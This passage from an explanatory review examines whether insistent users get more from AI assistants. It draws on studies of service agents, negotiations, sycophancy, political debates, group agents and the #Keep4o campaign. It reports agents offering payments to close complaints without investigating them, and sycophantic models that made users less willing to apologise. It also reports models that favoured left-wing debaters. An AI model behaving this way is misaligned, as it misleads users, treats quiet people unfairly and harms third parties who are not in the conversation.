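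Anthropic's project shows that people could talk an agent into giving up revenue, but not how much each further request gained them. Neither phase compared customers who asked once with customers who kept asking, and many employees were trying to find weaknesses.

### Compensation before anyone insists

Compensation for bad service usually involves discretion too. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, built 2,500 scenarios from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops and delivery services. A simulated customer knew the whole story but revealed it gradually, depending on how the agent responded. The agent could offer a goodwill payment at any point, and the table shows when three of the models first did.

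| Model | First turn | Second turn | Third turn or later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 17% | 8% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 48% | 9% | 12% |

The agents had heard on average only 19–26% of the relevant details when they made these offers. Qwen's customers nearly always received an offer before they could reject anything the agent said. r_0, the chance of a payment without pushback, was already so high that pushing back could hardly make a payment more likely, though it might still have increased the amount.

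Most models offered more for serious complaints than for minor ones, but Ng and colleagues think the agents used early payments as an easy way to close complaints without investigating them.

The researchers also gave customers four communication styles, based on how forceful and how friendly they were. Agents could be too accommodating with highly aggressive customers. With passive ones, they often reacted to what the customer said instead of taking the initiative. A passive customer could therefore do worse even if the agent never rewarded aggression, because important details might not come out.

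In a further test, agents that received the whole story at the start handled complaints more fairly on all three of the researchers' measures, and their goodwill offers rose moderately. Someone who explains everything unprompted may therefore get more than someone with the same complaint who waits for questions. That advantage would come from giving information rather than applying pressure, but it could still favour the people who push hardest.

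Agents can learn to give away less money without treating customers worse. Ng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on well-handled complaints and then on pairs of better and worse replies. Its average goodwill offer fell by 48%, while its fairness score rose from 2.95 to 3.58 out of 5. Language models played the customers and gave the scores, so real customers might judge the result differently.

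### Anger and hard bargaining

In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) tested the effect of anger while holding the product and budget constant. Five fairly old models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, haggled over 350 consumer products, with the same model playing both buyer and seller. The researchers told each side which emotion to display.

| Buyer's emotion | Negotiations that ended in a deal | Average discount when they did |
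|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.4% | 0% |
| Fear | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| None specified | 15.3% | 8.6% |
| Happiness | 28.9% | 10.1% |

Sellers lowered their prices about three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones, but 87% of the angry buyers' negotiations ended in rejection, so they rarely benefited. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts when they reached a deal, but they seldom reached one. Multiplying the average discount by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal gives an average saving per negotiation of about 2.9% of the retail price for happy buyers and 0.6% for fearful ones.

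Deal rates were low partly because half of the negotiations were designed with the buyer's budget below the seller's cost, which made a valid deal impossible. The angry buyers' failure also reflects how models act when told to be angry. A real customer who had shouted a price down might well accept it, and the sellers' faster concessions suggest that such a customer could do well.

Anger can also provoke the other side. *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution* (2025) analyses a large set of disputes between buyers and sellers, in which the buyers started out much angrier. When sellers responded angrily, both sides grew angrier and the dispute ended in an impasse. When sellers stayed calm, the buyer's anger faded and the two tended to settle. This is only a correlation, and sellers may find it easier to stay calm in disputes that are easy to settle. If calmness does help, an agent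 that always stays polite would remove one risk that angry customers normally face.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees, some of whom told their agents to negotiate aggressively while others asked for a friendly approach. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers with aggressive agents received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices.

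The choice of model mattered more than whether employees told their agents to bargain aggressively. For the same item, Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more on average as a seller than the weaker Haiku 4.5, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. Anthropic assigned the models at random, but employees chose their own instructions, so aggressive and friendly bargainers may have differed in other ways. A trial with 69 people could also have missed a small effect of aggressive instructions.

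No published experiment seems to have compared what service agents give to customers who accept a refusal and to customers who object repeatedly, when both make the same refund claim. Nor does anyone appear to have tested whether insistent customers reach human staff sooner.

### What a satisfaction score rewards

Businesses often measure their service by customer satisfaction ratings, and developers can train an agent on the same kind of score. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, did this at the Chinese delivery company Meituan. Simulated customers complained to the agents about late, damaged or missing food, then rated their satisfaction. An agent could issue one voucher per conversation, and the researchers wanted vouchers issued in fewer than 30% of conversations.

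Before rescaling, the reward for each of the agent's replies was

satisfaction + adherence to service principles − λ·v,

where v is 1 if the agent issues a voucher and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty λ adjusts during training, broadly rising when the agent issues too many vouchers and falling when it issues fewer than the limit allows. The table compares versions of a model with 7 billion parameters.

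| Version | Conversations with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.5% | 2.13 |
| Trained to imitate good service conversations | 41.7% | 2.00 |
| Trained on the reward, no voucher penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Trained on the reward, fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Trained on the reward, adjustable penalty | 30.8% | 2.74 |

Even without a penalty, the agent trained on satisfaction didn't give everyone a voucher. The adjustable penalty reduced vouchers further without lowering satisfaction. But the last three satisfaction scores are close together, and the tests used only 80 simulated customers.

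Under this formula, insistence could still get users a voucher. If service principles don't favour either choice, issuing one increases the reward whenever it raises satisfaction by more than λ, whether or not the complaint is justified.

In an invented example, 100 customers have equally good claims, and 30 of them insist on compensation. A voucher adds 0.4 to the satisfaction of those who insist, because they would otherwise leave angry, and 0.1 to that of the others. Without a penalty, the agent does best by giving everyone a voucher. To bring the rate down to 30%, λ has to settle between 0.1 and 0.4, and all 30 vouchers then go to the people who insist, because vouchers raise their satisfaction most. Controlling costs could therefore create a gap between customers that didn't exist when everyone got a voucher.

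Rewarding an agent for following service principles can counter the tendency to give in to insistent customers. In one conversation that Gao and colleagues present, a customer demanded a full refund for a bad meal but refused to send a photo. The trained agent still required the photo, referred the request for ordinary review and received a satisfaction score of 2 out of 5. In another, a cooperative customer sent a photo of a cold crepe, accepted a small voucher and gave a score of 4. The firm reply may have been correct, but its low satisfaction score reduced its reward.

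The broader results show little sign that difficult customers got vouchers more often. Gao and colleagues tested each agent on two groups, one with a larger share of uncooperative customers. With the adjustable penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model issued vouchers in 30.8% of conversations with the more difficult group and 34.6% with the easier one. For GPT-4.1, which had no special training, the rates were 70.0% and 70.4%. These are averages over mixed groups, so they could hide differences between individuals. Uncooperative customers may also have withheld evidence supporting a voucher, which could have cancelled out any benefit from insisting.

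A company could make such gaps less likely by replacing some discretion with rules, such as a fixed voucher whenever a photo shows that a meal arrived damaged. The email experiment suggests that many models would apply such a rule consistently if the system indicated whether the evidence was valid. The company would still have to decide what to do for honest customers who had no photo.

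## Who loses when an assistant gives way

A voucher for one insistent customer costs the delivery company money, but other customers lose only if they would otherwise have got more. The same test applies to anyone who might lose when an assistant gives way. A gap between assertive and quiet users doesn't show that the quiet users lose, because they might do just as badly if nobody insisted, like the quiet citizens in Slough's model.

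### The user who wins the argument

A user who pressures an assistant into accepting a false claim is the person most directly at risk. The commuter in the tax example risks a penalty, but if the tax office never notices, other taxpayers bear the cost.

Agreeable advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, they then either chose alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot or talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

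The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's leaning, but on average it still moved people away from their initial leanings. It also improved accuracy on questions with a right answer, by a modest 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot didn't moderate people's leanings, but it didn't make their choices measurably more extreme than they were with no chatbot.

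A sycophantic assistant probably leaves a user worse off than a franker one would, but the user may still be better off than with no assistant. The harm from a concession could be larger than Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest, because they didn't study users who argue a chatbot out of a correct answer.

### People outside the conversation

People often ask assistants about disputes with a partner, relative or flatmate who isn't there to give their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily 11 models take the user's side. On 3,027 requests for advice, people endorsed what the user had done or planned in 39% of replies that took a clear position, and the models did so about 48 percentage points more often. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the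 wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The paper's headline figure is that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, which seems to be an average of these two gaps.

Both comparisons have limits. The researchers chose Reddit posts that readers had condemned, so the human rate was zero by design. On the requests for advice, a typical model took a clear position in only 885 replies, and the rate excludes the rest. The models were also from 2025 or earlier.

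Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with one of two chatbots. Both ran on GPT-4o, according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). One had instructions to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified.

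Participants the chatbot agreed with were less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Their average willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the imagined disputes, and 10% lower in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. Those who received sycophantic replies may not have realised that the advice was one-sided. According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated both kinds of chatbot as equally objective.

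The other person in the dispute probably loses, although the researchers didn't measure the effect on that person. They also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so criticism may have made some participants more apologetic than they would have been on their own. In the real conflicts, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did compare a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, and found the harm described in its title.

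These studies concern agreement in general, so they apply to assertive users only if insisting produces more agreement. Suppose pushback caused the whole 9-point difference in sycophancy in Anthropic's guidance data, and each extra sycophantic conversation lowered the chance of an apology as much as sycophancy did in the letters. Pushing back would then lead to about 2 fewer apologies per 100 conversations (0.09 × 0.25). Both assumptions probably exaggerate the effect.

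The absent person can also consult an assistant. *When the market asks no price*, a paper on using chatbots for emotional support, cites a test in which models endorsed both sides in 48% of moral conflicts. In such cases neither side gains an advantage, but both may become less willing to settle.

### When both sides are present

An assistant that has to choose between two sides of an argument can't please both. People already ask chatbots to make such choices, for instance when they ask Grok to settle arguments on the social network X. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues tested models in this position in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), using 5,376 political debates from Debate.org, a website where readers voted for a winner. In one part of the study, they showed models both debaters' messages in the original order and recorded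 which debater each model preferred.

Models chose the debater who had won the readers' vote in 56.9% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The debaters' politics mattered more, with models preferring left-wing debaters in 61% of the comparisons that involved one and right-wing debaters in 33%. Models also preferred debaters whose arguments seemed expert in 61% of comparisons, and those who seemed to know little in 41%. Style of argument, such as appealing to emotion or asking questions, made less difference.

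The models' disagreement with the voters doesn't prove that the models were unfair, because voters may have chosen the side they already supported. Left-wing debaters may also have defended positions that the models favoured from the start. But when Elbouanani and colleagues had simulated users with different politics defend the same position, models were still 13.6 percentage points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument than the right-wing user's. Further training on text from Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, largely erased or reversed the political gap.

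Persistence helped users on both sides. Over five turns, acceptance of arguments for conservative positions rose from 7% to 27%, and for progressive ones from 40% to 68%. However, the researchers didn't test what happens when one user pushes harder than the other. Users who seem knowledgeable may have an advantage, but they aren't necessarily assertive. The study also covered only four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, so newer commercial assistants may behave differently.

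### Groups that share an assistant

The closest test of whether the most insistent member of a group prevails comes from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), each of five AI agents represented a simulated person in a discussion about dividing a budget among four priorities. Another model drafted the group's decision after each round. The researchers varied the instructions to each agent at random and measured how close the final budget was to what its person wanted:

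similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences for the four priorities).

If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80. A one-point increase means 1% of the budget has moved to where that person wanted it.

The table shows how much each factor raised similarity in 6,000 discussions between Google models. The figures for cooperation and message length are the average effect per step, scaled up to the whole range tested.

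| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| Having an agent in the discussion at all | 6.2 points |
| Writing about 100 words per message instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Being as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible | 3.1 points |
| Stating preferences as numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | 1.8 points |

An uncooperative agent therefore gained about half as much influence as a person gained by being represented at all. In a similar experiment with models from five companies, uncooperative agents also had more influence, but the effect was smaller. The budget was fixed, so any money that moved towards one person's priorities had to come from others. Anthis and colleagues don't report how that loss was divided among the other four members.

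The rules probably limited what insistence could achieve, because every agent sent one message per round. In an ordinary group chat, a persistent member can also write more often. But the advantage might shrink if everyone told their agents to be uncooperative. In a later experiment with 746 real participants, people with less cooperative agents were more in favour than average of having an agent represent them instead of joining the discussion themselves. One participant complained that their agent had been "steamrolled".

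Other research on shared assistants measures the effect of conflicting requests, but not of insistence. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 26 models requests from several people at once, with a stated order of authority. Nearly all the models carried out instructions less accurately when the requests conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 86% to 62%. The researchers suggest that models without a clear rule may favour assertive wording, but they didn't test this. The best models scored about 97 out of 100 at identifying which requests to accept under the stated rule.

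The order of requests may matter more than their tone. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) found that when one message contained two conflicting instructions, 72–95% of the replies that followed either instruction followed the first. This advantage shrank considerably when the instructions came in separate messages. If an assistant receives a group's requests as a single block of text, it could favour a quiet person whose request comes first over an insistent person who comes second.

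A group member may not notice that someone else's preference has prevailed. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) found that models typically recommended one option to a group without first asking how to combine the members' preferences, such as by following the majority or by avoiding any option that someone strongly disliked.

### Quiet users of the same product

Most users of an assistant are not in a group together, and conceding to one doesn't by itself change the answers others get. One user's gain can leave a quiet user worse off if they depend on the same limited resource or if the exchange changes the model they share.

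Staff time is one such resource. Suppose a company has N valid complaints, enough staff to review K of them, and m complainants who insist on a review. If m is no larger than K and the staff review those cases first, a quiet customer's chance of a review is

(K − m) ÷ (N − m),

instead of K ÷ N if they choose at random. With 200 complaints, 50 reviews and 40 insistent customers, the quiet customers' chance falls from 25% to about 6%. With enough staff to review all 200 cases, the insistent customers would cost the others only some waiting time. A limit on refunds or vouchers works in the same way.

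A change to the shared model can help or harm quiet users, depending on whether the complaints behind it were justified and whether quiet users want the same things as those who complained.

Companies can also give everyone what a few people asked for. *赛博义父终于扛不住了* (梁, 2026), a Chinese article about OpenAI's coding tool Codex, describes users who begged the product's head to reset their usage limits. In October 2026 he promised that each day for 28 days there would be either a noticeable improvement or a reset for all users, and resets followed on 14 of those days. Users who had never asked got the resets too, although people who had nearly used up their allowance gained more from them. The resets took computing power, and they stopped at the end of the month, which the article links to OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity.

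### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Users can also push back against a company's decisions. On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Techzine reports that OpenAI also brought back several other models after complaints, and that the company says feedback from GPT-4o's users shaped its newer models.

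The campaign delayed GPT-4o's removal by about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Business and education customers could use it in customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model remained available to software developers, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) says this access will end in January 2027.

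In October 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) that some supporters were still campaigning for OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run it. Other users have started a petition, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026), asking OpenAI to keep Standard Voice Mode alongside the newer version instead of retiring it on 11 December as planned.

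One reading of #Keep4o is that a vocal minority got its way. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from the first nine days, and they came from 381 accounts, or about four posts each. OpenAI said it restored GPT-4o after feedback from "a subset" of paying users. By early 2026, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day, according to company figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

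That percentage probably understates support for the model. After August 2025, free users of ChatGPT couldn't choose GPT-4o, and subscribers had to select it because it was no longer the default. ChatGPT also had about 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. The 381 accounts aren't a reliable measure of support either, since many people who missed the model may never have posted about it.

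The other reading is that people had suffered a real loss and had no better way to object. Lai found that about 27% of the posts expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o and 13% described depending on it, for example for work. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that dissatisfied people can either leave ("exit") or complain ("voice"). Leaving was little use to someone who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o.

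Many of the posts also objected to how OpenAI had made the change. Among the 31 that used words such as "forced", 52% demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with about 15% of the rest. Thirty-one posts are too few for a precise estimate, but the difference fits the idea that people protest more strongly when a company gives them no choice.

Both readings can be true, since a small group can have a serious grievance. OpenAI could have found out how many others shared it by surveying a random sample of users, or by offering both models equally prominently and counting how many people chose each. The group's subscriptions may have mattered as much as its persistence, because a company has a financial reason to keep paying customers.

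It is hard to identify anyone who lost when OpenAI restored GPT-4o. People who preferred GPT-5 could still use it. Running older models takes computing capacity that could serve other users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that another older model, GPT-4.5, needed "a lot of GPUs", the chips that run AI models. But no published figures show that other users got slower or more limited service as a result. The campaign's influence on newer models could matter more, because those models also serve people who never asked for GPT-4o's warmth and may not want it.

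The campaigners may have lost out themselves, since GPT-4o agreed inappropriately much more often than GPT-5.2 in tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.
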